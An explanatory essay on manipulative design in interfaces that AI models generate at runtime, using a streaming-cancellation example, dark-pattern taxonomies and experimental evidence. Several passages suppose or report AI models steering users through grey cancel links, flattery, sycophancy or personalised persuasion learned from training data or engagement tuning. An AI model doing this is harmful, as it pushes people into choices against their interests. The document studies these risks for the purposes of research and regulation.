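# Manipulative design in interfaces generated by AI models at runtime

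## What is an interface built by an AI model while it is in use?

A generated interface is a screen that an AI model creates at the moment of use, including its layout, wording and controls, for one request or one person. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and code and can generate both. Chatbots built on these models used to answer in paragraphs, but since late 2025 some of the most widely used ones have also answered with maps, calculators, forms and rows of buttons, which may never appear again in the same form.

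Manipulative design means an interface feature that steers people towards choices they would not make if well informed and unhindered. Researchers and regulators also call it a "dark pattern" or "deceptive design". People usually attribute such features to a designer or sales team that wanted more revenue, but a generated interface may contain one that nobody asked for. A model could reproduce manipulative features that were common in the web pages it was trained on, or it could develop them after a company tunes it on what people click, buy or keep. Studies would have to show whether either happens in practice, and little of the evidence so far comes from screens that a model generated during use.

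### Four ways to make a cancellation screen

A customer of a hypothetical video-streaming service wants to cancel a monthly subscription and looks for the screen to do it. The service collects another month's charge whenever someone gives up halfway. A decent version of the screen shows when access ends and has a plain button that cancels the subscription. A worse version has "Keep my plan" on a large coloured button, the cancel option in small grey type underneath, and a list of everything the customer is about to lose.

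In the oldest arrangement a designer draws one fixed screen and every customer gets it. Somebody wrote it, somebody else probably approved it, and an angry customer can point to it. Many companies now personalise instead: staff write several versions, perhaps one with a discount and one with an offer to pause, and software picks a version for each customer. The picking may be automatic and even unkind, but a person can sit down and read all the candidates. (This gets shakier when the software mixes parts. Five headlines, four offers and three layouts make sixty screens, and it is quite possible that nobody has looked at all sixty.)

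When a model generates an interface at design time, a developer can inspect it before any customer sees it. For example, a developer might ask a model for the code of a cancellation page, then publish that page to everyone. The code may well contain manipulative features, such as grey type and a list of what the customer will lose. If the developer publishes the page without checking it, they have neglected a review they could have done.

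With a generated interface, the request comes before the screen. The customer types "cancel my subscription", the model composes a page, and the browser displays it. Company staff cannot review the page in advance because it does not exist yet, and reviewing it before display would make every customer wait. The first person to see the page is therefore the customer, whom it may be steering. The company can still review the model's instructions, the parts it may use, samples from test runs and saved copies of old screens.

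Such a screen often involves two businesses. The provider trains and supplies the model, and the operator uses it to build screens for its own customers, as the streaming service does here. Google is both when its Gemini model answers someone in Google's own app. Either business can write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request and that the user usually doesn't see.

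### From a request to a page

*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes one working system in some detail and includes an illustrative system prompt of about 3,000 words from an early research prototype. In one of the prompt's worked examples, which is convenient to follow here, someone who will be staying at the InterContinental in Singapore wants a sightseeing jog of up to 10 kilometres.

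The model receives the system prompt before that message arrives. The prompt opens with a "core philosophy" of building an interactive application even where a sentence would do, avoiding long stretches of text, checking facts by searching, and leaving out any control that does not work. It continues with examples, planning instructions, and then a long technical section on formats and tools. Software fills in the date, and the user's location if they have shared it.

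The prompt also gives the model steps to follow before it writes any code. The model interprets the request, chooses an application, plans the content, lists the facts and pictures it needs, and runs the searches. It then drafts about a dozen possible features and drops the weak or unverified ones. For the jogger, the searches should find the hotel's coordinates and nearby sights, and the intended result is a map with one to three routes, markers for the sights, and controls for switching between routes.

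The tools are on a server. Some results, such as search findings, go back to the model. Others go straight to the user's browser. For these, the model writes an image address that contains a description, and the server finds or generates the picture when the browser loads the page. In that case, the complete page first exists in the user's browser.

The model produces a single web page, with code for its structure, appearance and behaviour. Small programs called post-processors then correct common faults, report errors and analyse the page, and the browser displays the result. This can take a minute or two. Google's researchers roughly halved the wait by streaming the page, so that people can start using the top while the model is still writing the rest. A check that needs the whole page would be awkward to combine with streaming.

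Two small experiments in the same paper suggest how much the writer of a system prompt can shape the pages people get. In one, Leviathan and colleagues replaced the short passage on style with more detailed ones, called "Classic" and "Wizard Green", and the pages changed to match, including their generated pictures and icons. In the other, they removed the core philosophy and its accompanying examples, then had people compare the results. They scored the comparisons with Elo ratings, in which a version gains points by winning against others. The full prompt scored 1553, a minimal prompt covering only the image tools and valid page code scored 1496, and the prompt without its philosophy and examples scored 1451. Changing a few paragraphs of the prompt affected pages across the whole set of requests. Neither experiment tested an instruction to keep customers subscribed, but such an instruction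 would also reach the model through the system prompt.

### Free code, or a catalogue of parts

The system above lets the model write any web code, so it can create a button that no designer at Google drew. The alternative is a component catalogue, a fixed set of approved interface parts from which a model may compose a screen. The model specifies the parts, their text and their order (for example, a heading followed by two labelled buttons), and the app draws them. Leviathan and colleagues call an older version of this "Templated UI" and present their own work as a break with it, since a catalogue cannot produce an ant colony simulation unless it already contains a simulator.

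A catalogue can serve as a safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on what it contains and who chooses the words. Suppose the streaming service's catalogue contains a big coloured button and a small text link, both acceptable on their own. A model can still put "Keep my plan" on the button and the option to cancel on the link. Nobody has reviewed that arrangement, even though a person has reviewed every component.

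Open formats exist for both approaches. Google's A2UI uses the catalogue approach. The model sends a description of the screen as structured data, and the app builds the screen from components it already has, without running any code from the model.

MCP Apps extends the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to outside tools and data. Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* describes the extension as a way for a tool to return an interface along with its results, as web code that the chat application displays in a sandboxed iframe. An iframe is a web page embedded in another, and the sandbox restricts what the inner page can do to the outer one. This lets outside services keep their own look inside someone else's chatbot. OpenAI offers an optional library of ready-made buttons, cards and input controls to developers building these apps for its chatbot, ChatGPT.

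With MCP Apps, the streaming service could put its cancellation page inside a ChatGPT conversation, but that alone would not make the page a generated interface. If the service's staff wrote the code a year ago, the page is a fixed screen in a new place, and someone had ample opportunity to review it. The iframe sandbox protects the chat application from the page, but it does not protect the customer from manipulative design within the page, such as grey type.

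### What Google's raters compared

The main evidence that people like generated pages comes from the Google paper, which studied interfaces of the runtime kind, though raters saw stored copies. Leviathan and colleagues sampled 100 prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and excluded 8 as potentially nonsensical or sensitive. They showed human raters pairs of answers to the remaining 92 prompts, side by side. Two raters saw each pair and could prefer either answer or stay neutral.

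Raters preferred the generated page to formatted text, the usual chatbot answer with headings and bullet points, in 82.8% of comparisons, and preferred the text in 13.9%. When they compared the generated page with one made by a human expert, they preferred the expert's page 50.0% of the time and the generated page 35.3%, and were neutral in the remaining 14.7%. The paper adds the neutral ratings to the generated page's wins to claim that generated pages are at least comparable in half of cases. The experts were freelance web developers who earned $100 to $130 a page, typically spent three to five hours on each, and were allowed to use AI tools. Their pages are a fair benchmark for quick professional work, but a lower standard than a screen that a product team has refined over months.

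The quality of the model mattered a lot. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and smaller Google model, 60% of outputs had errors, while with Gemini 3 none did. This partly explains why these products arrived when they did. The comparison used stored copies of the generated pages, so it left out waiting time, which would have counted against them.

All of this measured preference. The researchers did not test for manipulation, and their set-up was poorly suited to finding it because the raters had no subscription to cancel and no money at stake, and no operator stood to gain from what they did next. The researchers also designed the experts' commission to keep outside considerations, such as search-engine ranking, from influencing the pages. The 82.8% is therefore good evidence that people find generated pages more appealing than text, but it has almost no bearing on whether such a page would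 let them cancel a streaming subscription. The appeal might even come partly from features that also steer users, such as a large, prominent button, and a preference score cannot separate the two effects.

### Where people meet these screens

Google began rolling out generated interfaces on 18 November 2025. According to the launch post, *Generative UI* by Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025), the Gemini app got two experiments, "dynamic view" and "visual layout", and some users would at first see only one of them. In dynamic view, the model designs and codes a new interactive answer for each prompt. On the same day, Google added generated interfaces to AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, for Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States. It added them to AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, in August 2026. That last step matters for scale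 because people see overviews during ordinary searches, without opening a chatbot.

OpenAI released ChatGPT's version, Intelligent UI, with the GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe answers that combine text, pictures and interactive elements, such as side-by-side comparisons, calculators, bill splitters and games. Paying users got it first, and the rollout to the free plan and the cheaper Go plan started a day later. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically, so a person who types a question expecting a paragraph may get a set of buttons instead.

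Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports from OpenAI's press briefing that the answers draw on a library of components on which OpenAI "pretrained" the GPT-6 models. Pretraining strictly means the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, but a news report may use the word loosely for later practice with the library. On either reading, the models learn the components in training, whereas Google's research prototype relied heavily on written instructions. Intelligent UI therefore seems closer to the catalogue approach than Google's system does, though it is hard to say how close. A game needs its own rules, which suggests that the components are very flexible or that the model adds some code to them.

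We cannot tell from a list of parts which arrangements of them the model learned to favour in this kind of training. OpenAI says it aims to make the interfaces useful, and Wheatley quotes the product manager Aarush Selvan on making "learning complex topics easier". The demonstrations at the briefing were a diagram of a seven-speed bicycle and a lamb roast recipe, which adjusts its quantities to the number of guests and has little obvious potential to deceive users.

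### Who gains from the next tap

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI added a "Try on" button to ChatGPT's product listings for clothes and accessories. The user takes or uploads a selfie, sees the item on themselves, and can save the product to a list of favourites. ChatGPT keeps the photo for future try-ons unless the user deletes it. OpenAI announced the button six days before Intelligent UI and as a separate feature, so the announcement does not show that the listings are generated interfaces. But the listings appear in ChatGPT, where a model can now also build a comparison table or a form.

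Google's researchers evidently expected commercial questions too, since their second test set of 100 hand-picked requests includes "Which phone is the best?", "Dresses for the summer" and a comparison of air fryers. Whoever composes the answer to such a request decides which product comes first, how large its picture is and which drawbacks appear. Sellers have an interest in each decision.

There is less evidence on advertising. *ChatGPT by OpenAI*, a listing on the new-software site Product Hunt, records the launch on 6 May 2026 of "Ads in ChatGPT", a tool for advertisers to create, manage and measure campaigns. Advertisers can evidently buy some form of ad and measure what people do afterwards. This doesn't establish where the ads appear or whether a model composes any of the screen around them. A sponsored product inside a comparison table laid out by the model would be much more troubling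 than an ad in a marked box below an answer, which would, at least in principle, leave the generated part unchanged.

Providers have a stake of their own because they sell subscriptions. Google offered generated interfaces in AI Mode to paying subscribers first, which gave people a reason to subscribe. OpenAI sells several paid plans, the most expensive at $500 a month. Both companies therefore have cancellation screens like the one in the example, and their models could generate such screens. However, neither Google's launch post nor OpenAI's entry on Intelligent UI includes one among its examples.

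In the streaming service example, most of the financial benefit goes to the operator, which keeps the monthly fee if the customer stays. The provider earns from the operator's use of the model whatever the customer decides, and gains indirectly if good retention figures persuade the operator to keep using it. The system prompt is written by someone whose employer loses revenue when the cancellation link is easy to find. That person can prefer the version of the prompt that leads to fewer cancellations without wanting the link to be grey, or even having thought of it.

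## What makes a design manipulative if nobody meant it to be?

When the term "dark pattern" was new, it would not have covered a grey cancellation link that nobody had intended. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in a blog post in July 2010. Designers already used "antipatterns" for interfaces that are bad through laziness or error. Brignull (2010), in *Dark Patterns*, contrasted these with designs carefully crafted, with a good understanding of psychology, to trick users. He also set up a website to "name and shame" the companies responsible and to help designers refuse unethical requests, according to an old page of the site, Deceptive Design's *Dark Pattern*. A definition that required intent suited this project, because it is hard to shame a company for an accident.

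In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design*, Gray, Kou and colleagues (2018) analysed 118 examples of dark patterns that practitioners had identified, and sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. They argued that in all of them, value to shareholders had displaced value to users.

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) used software to search for such designs. A crawler visited about 11,000 shopping sites, added products to the cart and went to the checkout. The researchers grouped the text it collected and inspected the groups by hand. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites visited. This is a lower bound, because the method covered only text, on a sample of product pages. It would probably have missed a cancel link in small grey type. The researchers also found 22 outside companies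 that supplied such features ready-made. So in 2019 a shop could already show customers a fake countdown that nobody there had designed, though somebody there had presumably chosen to install it.

By 2022 there were too many competing lists of dark patterns. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged most of the 262 entries from ten lists, half of them from regulators, into 65 types on three levels. The lowest level describes particular arrangements on a screen, the middle level describes the user expectation that the design subverts, and the top level has five general strategies. Four of the five come from the 2018 list. The fifth, social engineering, replaced nagging, which became a type of forced action. The paper's definition covers design choices that impair people's ability to choose freely and with good information, "regardless of the designer's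 intent".

Brignull now prefers "deceptive design" to "dark patterns", and *Theorizing Deception* (2024), a review of research in the field, gives two reasons for the shift: "deceptive" is more accurate, and "dark" associates darkness with badness. Gray and colleagues kept the old term because no other term covers both coercion and deception. The grey link example supports their point, since nothing on that screen is false.

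The table paraphrases their five strategies and applies each to the streaming service's cancellation screen.

| Strategy | What it does | On the cancellation screen |
|---|---|---|
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through the look or wording of the screen, so that people get confused or miss an option | "Keep my plan" is a large coloured button and the cancel option is small grey type |
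| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be, which puts people off | A customer who joined online has to telephone to cancel |
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would have made people object | An offer to "pause" leaves out that charges restart after 30 days |
| Forced action | Makes people do something extra, or give information, before they can continue | The cancel button does not work until the customer fills in a survey |
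| Social engineering | Uses mental shortcuts or social pressure to make one action more likely | The timer on a discount restarts whenever the page reloads |

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) describes a real case in which members of the clothing brand Savage X Fenty could join online but had to call customer care to leave.

These taxonomies describe interfaces that people designed in advance, and none of the evidence behind them comes from generated interfaces. The strategies still apply to a screen that a model composes, but a screenshot is often not enough to identify them. A reviewer could see the grey type, but to recognise the other examples they would need to know how the customer joined, what happens after 30 days, or whether the timer is real.

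### Does somebody have to know?

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. On this definition, the same screen could be a dark pattern if a retention team designed it but not if a model generated it.

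But "knowingly" is a weaker requirement than "on purpose". If the streaming service receives a hundred complaints about grey links and doesn't change its system prompt, it then knows what its screens do. The definition could plausibly cover screens generated after that, but it would still miss the ones that led to the complaints.

Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer compared 19 definitions from research papers, legislation and official reports. By their count, eight required the designer to intend the effect, eight did not mention the designer's role, and three required designers to abuse their knowledge of human behaviour. This may overstate the support for intent, because two of the eight definitions counted as requiring it are American legislative texts that also cover designs with the "substantial effect" of impairing choice.

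Their alternative is to describe the interface. They list six attributes, five of them from the 2019 crawl:

- asymmetric: one option is harder to find or choose than another
- restrictive: an option that should be there is missing
- covert: people cannot see how the design is influencing them
- deceptive: the design creates a false belief
- information hiding: necessary facts are obscured or come late
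- disparate treatment: one group of users gets a worse deal than another

The attributes do not explain why a design is bad, so the three researchers add four grounds for objecting to it: harm to the individual, harm to society or the market, conflict with regulation, and loss of autonomy. A design can be objectionable on one ground but not another. For example, a screen that pressures someone into a plan that happens to suit them does no financial harm but still interferes with their decision.

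A definition based on effects also needs a threshold. Luguri and Strahilevitz propose that a design is a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept an offer. Above that threshold, most acceptances are due to the design, provided it puts off nobody who would otherwise have accepted. If a share *p* accepts on a plain screen and a larger share *q* accepts on the suspect one, the design accounts for (*q* − *p*)/*q* of the acceptances, which is more than half exactly when *q* is more than 2*p*. For example, if 10% accept on the plain screen and 25% on the other, the design accounts for 15 of every 25 acceptances. Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition includes "knowingly", but their practical test does not depend on what anybody knew.

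### Manipulation without a decision

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, adapt the concept to chatbots and include manipulative strategies "whether intentionally designed or emergent". They include both partly because training data and models are so opaque that outsiders often cannot tell whether a strategy was intended. They argue that biased training data, or a badly calibrated attempt to make a model behave well, can lead to manipulation that no developer foresaw. They cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic had the side effect of making them less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree.

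Their own experiment tested how people perceive manipulative chatbot answers. It showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative answer and a neutral one. The results don't measure how often training produces manipulative answers, and they concern text rather than screens, but they are still useful for choosing a definition. Participants readily noticed privacy intrusions and commercial agendas but often took flattery and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, so a definition that relied on people noticing would miss the subtler cases. A few preferred a manipulative answer even after recognising it, because it was comforting or convenient. Participants also disagreed about whether the company, the model or the user was responsible.

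Zinke-Wehlmann (2026), working alone, reviewed 28 studies in *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* and also concluded that manipulative behaviour can appear without malicious intent. The conclusion relies on a 2023 framework by Carroll and colleagues, in which a system may manipulate because it imitates its training data or because its training objective, such as engagement, favours manipulation. This makes unintended manipulation plausible, but the argument is conceptual and concerns AI systems in general, so claims about generated interfaces need separate evidence.

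### The argument for leaving intent out

Gray and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues, both seem to rely on an argument like this one:

1. The trouble with a manipulative screen is what happens to the person using it, who loses money, privacy, time or a choice.
2. What happens to that person depends on the screen and their circumstances, and not on how the screen came about.
3. A definition meant for finding and preventing such screens should cover every screen that causes the trouble.
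4. So it should not require that anybody intended the effect.

The second premise is hard to deny for a single visit, since the customers on Monday and Tuesday see the same grey type. It is less secure over time, because a retention team that wants fewer cancellations will replace a trick once customers learn to spot it, whereas an honest developer who hears about an accidental flaw will probably fix it.

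The first premise is more debatable. Philosophers describe manipulation as denying people authorship of their own decisions, and many people would resent being tricked by someone more than being misled by a badly designed page. If that insult is part of the harm, an accidental design does less harm. This seems right, but it only makes deliberate manipulation worse than the accidental kind, which still leaves the customer paying for another month.

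The third premise applies only to finding and preventing manipulative designs. Someone deciding on a punishment may well want to consider intent, and legal systems differ on whether they must.

Critics also worry about what else such a definition would cover, since all marketing shapes preferences to some degree. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer concede that a standard based on individual welfare gives little guidance on where to draw the line. Mathur and colleagues partly answer this in the 2019 paper, which says that free returns or several photographs of a product help to persuade people to buy but do not subvert their decisions. One way to apply this distinction is to imagine telling the customer exactly what the feature is and why it works. A customer who learns that the photographs are there to sell the coat may still want it, but one who learns that the countdown is fake has lost their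 reason to hurry. Emotional advertising falls somewhere between the two, and I doubt that any definition will classify all of it cleanly.

The other worry is that an effect-based definition may count designs that are merely bad. A cancellation page so broken that customers can neither cancel nor accept an offer hinders them without steering them towards either choice. But if only the cancel button fails, the page steers people towards paying, and the definition has to count it even when the cause is a typing error in the code. This result is uncomfortable because "manipulative" sounds like an accusation, but it is easier to accept if the word describes the screen and leaves open who, if anyone, deserves blame.

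Some writers narrow the category by asking who benefits from a design rather than what its designer intended. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes two conditions. The product must lack something that is standard for its function, and the difference must benefit the designer or owner at the user's expense. *Dark Patterns as Disloyal Design* (2025) likewise centres on "wrongful self-dealing". Both would exclude a broken page that benefits no one. But if a streaming service's cancel button fails by accident, it could still meet the two conditions in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, since the service keeps the fee.

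### Four hard cases

A bright red button is a fair warning when it says "Delete my viewing history". When it says "Cancel subscription" and sits next to a green "Keep my plan", the red may suggest that leaving is dangerous, even though the customer could rejoin the next day. A test that requires a knowing designer has to establish why somebody chose red, and for a generated interface there may be nobody to ask. The list of attributes gives grounds for suspicion because the two options have unequal weight, but every option has to have some colour and position. Better evidence would come from giving both buttons the same colour and seeing whether more of the people who came to cancel succeed.

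Suppose the screen preselects "End access when the paid month runs out" over "End access today". This suits most people, who have paid for the month. Whoever chose the default may have known that people tend to leave defaults alone, as employers do when they automatically enrol staff in a savings plan. A design is therefore not manipulative merely because whoever chose it knew how it works. The default could still fail a parent who wants the service off a child's tablet tonight, unless the other option is in plain view. If it misleads some customers, somebody has to decide how many are too many. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer mention two possible thresholds, a majority and "a significant minority", the standard in American guidelines on undisclosed advertising. "It suits most people" is a weaker excuse for a generated interface, because the model could have set a different default for this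 parent.

An omitted privacy notice is hard to assess because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Suppose a cancellation page asks why the customer is leaving but doesn't mention that the service will use the answer for advertising. The model may have left the notice out without anyone knowingly hiding it. Gray and colleagues have two similarly named types that might apply, "hiding information" under sneaking and "hidden information" under interface interference. The omission matters to the customer if the notice would have changed what they typed. If the service used the answer only to process the cancellation, the omission might break a rule, but it would hardly have steered anyone. To notice the omission, a reviewer needs a standard from outside the screen, and *Beyond Dark Patterns* offers one.

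In the last case, a screen offers "Switch to a yearly plan" and "Stay monthly" on equal buttons, with the full price of each, but the service shows it only to people who are about to miss the start of a live match. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, calls the privacy version of this "Last Minute Consent", which means asking people to agree to data collection when they are in a hurry or impatient to finish. The manipulation is in the timing and the choice of audience, so comparing the two buttons won't reveal it. If the same people would mostly stay monthly when they weren't in a hurry, the screen is manipulative, whether a manager wrote the rule or software learned that hurried people say yes.

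### When everyone sees a different screen

Researchers usually look for asymmetry by comparing the options on one screen. Mathur and colleagues limited the term to explicit choices in the interface. To measure a design's effect, researchers compare people who saw the suspect screen with people who saw a plain one. Both methods work well when thousands of people see the same page. But perhaps only one person ever sees a given generated screen, so it has no acceptance rate to compare. A researcher could save the screen and show it to a thousand volunteers, but if the model had adapted it to one customer's habits, the volunteers would be the wrong people to test it on.

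Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer suggest other baselines: what a regulation specifies or what users reasonably prefer or expect; a nearly identical design without the suspect feature; or a competitor's design for the same choice. The first, like the standard function in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, carries over best to generated interfaces because it does not need a second screen for comparison. A service could decide in advance that a cancellation page must state when access ends, offer a working cancel button as prominent as any alternative, and stop the charges. A reviewer can check every generated page against that list, however different the pages look. The list would not catch the problem in the example of the hurried football fan.

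Gray and colleagues describe a type of manipulative design called "personalization", in which a service uses personal data to shape what someone sees in a way that manipulates their goals and hides alternatives. Treating customers differently can also help them, as when a service shows larger type to someone with poor eyesight. Now suppose that 5% of a service's cancellation screens have a grey link that makes cancelling harder. If these screens are scattered at random, the service has a fault that steers a few customers. If they go mainly to customers who have abandoned forms before, the rate is still 5%, but the model is giving the obstacle to the people most likely to give up. Each screen looks the same in both cases, so finding the difference requires comparing many screens and customers.

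### A definition that fits

The closest published definition comes from Mathur and colleagues (2019), who describe design choices that benefit an online service by "coercing, steering, or deceiving users" into decisions they might not make if fully informed and able to select alternatives. The definition needs two changes to fit generated interfaces. It must drop the requirement that the service benefits, because a model might copy a fake countdown into a booking page for a free museum tour, where nobody gains from rushing users. It must also relax "fully informed", because hardly anyone knows everything about a streaming plan.

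Those two changes lead back to the working definition of manipulative design, which is an interface feature that steers people towards choices they would not make if well informed and unhindered. The feature can be a colour, a phrase, a default, an omission, the moment when a screen appears or the rule that decides who gets it. It steers people if it makes a choice more likely than it would be on a plain screen that does the same job and appears at an ordinary moment. A design can meet this definition even if no designer intended it and no company profits, but what the operator and the provider knew still affects how much blame each deserves.

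## How far do manipulative designs change what people do?

Luguri and Strahilevitz, who proposed the doubling threshold, also ran two large experiments on American adults, with nearly 2,000 people in the first and nearly 4,000 in the second. After participants finished a survey about privacy, the site told them it had signed them up for identity-theft protection. The service would be free for six months, then billed monthly unless they opted out now. To make the bill believable, the site told them it had worked out their postal address. Nobody paid, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

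The neutral version had plain buttons for accepting and declining. The mild version preselected "Accept and continue (recommended)" and put refusal behind "Other options", where people had to say that they did not want to protect their data and then give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft, where people had to stay for ten seconds each, and a confusingly worded final question. The acceptance rate was 11.3% for the neutral version, 25.8% for the mild one and 41.9% for the aggressive one. By the formula in the previous section, the design accounts for 56% of the acceptances in the mild version and 73% in the aggressive one.

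The second experiment tested tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. The mild version also provoked much less anger than the aggressive one, so a company that wants to keep its customers' goodwill would probably choose it.

### What happens when people have to pay

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, doubt that these participants believed they would be charged, because the price made little or no difference to whether they accepted. The researchers therefore built a website for a fictitious investment product, asked people in the UK to evaluate it, and then offered them the product. Anyone who accepted went to a payment page and had to choose an amount of at least £10 before learning that the product did not exist. The final sample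 of 2,252 people included a group whose results the researchers set aside because of a technical fault.

| Version of the offer | Clicked "Proceed to payment" | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| "Reject" button in light grey | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens without a way to decline | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Wording that shames people for refusing | 55.4% | 11.3% |

The grey button is the closest published test of the grey cancellation link, and it had the largest effect of the three designs. Zac and colleagues conclude that a payment step weakens manipulative designs. This holds in percentage points, as the grey button's advantage fell from about 22 points at the first click to 7 at the payment stage. But its relative effect grew, from a factor of 1.4 on the first click to 1.9 on payment choices. The second factor is just short of the doubling threshold, but the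 button still accounts for nearly half of the people who chose an amount. For the other two designs, the difference at the payment stage was too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

The neutral offer was not perfectly neutral either, because it had a green button for proceeding and a red one for rejecting. A cancellation screen has no payment step to slow people down, because the streaming service already has the customer's card details.

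### Did people get something they didn't want?

In *Testing for Manipulation*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues tried to measure directly whether people act against their own preferences, which acceptance rates don't show. They asked 7,430 people in six European countries how large a monthly discount they would need before letting an entertainment service share their data. Later they offered each person a package with data protection and a cheaper one without it, with the discount set €2.50 below what that person had asked for. Participants who chose the cheaper package therefore contradicted their earlier answer and also lost most of their bonus.

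Among participants paid to explain their choice, 37.8% contradicted themselves on the plain screen. Hiding the data-sharing terms behind three dots raised that share by 12.3 percentage points, and a message playing on regret ("Don't waste time looking for what to watch") raised it by 6.0. The high share on the plain screen suggests that the stated discounts only roughly reflected what people wanted, or that the plain screen was also confusing because it showed one price per year and the other per quarter.

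In a smaller follow-up, where people chose between lotteries, an emotional message again produced more inconsistent choices. Highlighting one option did not reliably do so, which conflicts with the earlier result for the grey button. However, highlighting an option is not quite the same as fading the other, and people may examine lotteries more carefully than a pop-up. Still, two designs that both count as interface interference had very different results, so an auditor who finds one on a generated interface can't infer its effect from the category.

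Experiments on live services are rarer. Bogliacino and colleagues cite one by Chile's consumer protection authority, which tested cookie notices on its own website and found that a privacy-friendly default worked best. They also cite two that found drip pricing, where compulsory charges appear only during checkout, had large effects on purchases. These experiments show that behaviour changed, but they did not separately measure what the customers wanted.

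*A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) finds broad agreement that these designs change behaviour, though how much varies widely. It also finds that outside attempts to protect people have mostly failed. Bogliacino and colleagues likewise tried asking people to confirm their choice, which made no detectable difference. All of this evidence comes from fixed screens that people designed. We can use it to infer what a grey button may do on a generated interface, but not how often a model would put one there.

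### Who is most affected?

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that education affected how strongly people responded to manipulative designs, whereas Zac and colleagues found little sign that income, education or age did. Schaffner and colleagues' review mostly supports the second result, as significant links between personal characteristics and the size of the effect were uncommon in the experiments they covered. Similarly, the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns: Can Consumers Break Out?* reports an experiment with over 1,700 Americans on a mock streaming site, in which several manipulative designs led people across age, income and education groups to give up more privacy. The designs worked even on participants who had been told to choose the most private settings.

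People may still differ in how susceptible they are. Experiments large enough to find an average effect are often too small to compare subgroups. Age and income may also be poor predictors of susceptibility. Zac and colleagues cite Stango and Zinman, who found that biases in decision-making varied more within the most educated group than between the most and least educated. Some people may be much easier to steer than others even if demographic categories don't identify them.

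Bogliacino and colleagues found that participants in a hurry made more mistakes than those who took their time, but that the manipulative design caused fewer of them. The hurried participants had a bonus that shrank with every second, and about 45% of them contradicted themselves on the plain screen. Hiding information raised that share by only 5.8 percentage points, less than half the increase among participants who took their time. With information hidden, the share was roughly 50% in both groups.

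### The case for tailoring

Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) argues that designs tailored to the individual are the greater danger. Advertisers have always used general human weaknesses. An online company can also record what each customer does, work out when and how that person chooses badly, and change the offer to suit. In Calo's view, such a company could create weaknesses as well as exploit existing ones.

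Karen Yeung's *"Hypernudge"* (2017) adds a feedback loop to the nudge, a change in how options appear that makes one choice more likely without removing the others, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. In a hypernudge, software tracks how a person responds, adjusts what they see next, and uses data from everyone else to improve its predictions. Both works predate generated interfaces, which would be a natural place to try hypernudges.

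Even if a manipulative design affects some people more than others, tailoring designs to each person may not add much. Suppose 100 customers come to cancel their streaming subscription, and a grey link makes 40 of them 30 percentage points more likely to give up on cancelling and the other 60 only 5 points more likely. The average effect is 15 points, and the effect on the most susceptible group is 30. But if the grey link is the most effective design for both groups, the service gains nothing by telling them apart, because it would show everyone the same link.

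Now suppose a countdown moves every customer by 10 points. The service can give the countdown to the 60 and keep the grey link for the 40, which raises the average from 15 to 18. The gain from knowing the customers is 3 points. In general, if *p*ᵢ(*d*) is the chance that customer *i* stays after seeing design *d*, then

gain from tailoring = average over *i* of [max over *d* of *p*ᵢ(*d*)] − max over *d* of [average over *i* of *p*ᵢ(*d*)].

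The first term gives each customer the design that works best on them, and the second gives everyone the best single design. (Knowing who the 40 are might still pay if the service wanted to spare the others a screen they would complain about.)

### What personal data has added in experiments

The most quoted figure on personalisation comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), who had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents personalisation as a "decisive factor", citing two of their numbers, a 64.4% success rate and an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. These are the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%. The 64.4% is roughly how often GPT-4 with personal data did better than a human, excluding ties, not the share of people who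 changed their minds. The human had no personal data, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

Other experiments find that personalisation has a smaller effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and found that further training and better prompts increased persuasion much more than personalisation did. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donation appeals that a model tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both, so a company with poor data could get worse results by personalising. There is also less evidence than the number of papers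 suggests, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly implemented personalisation.

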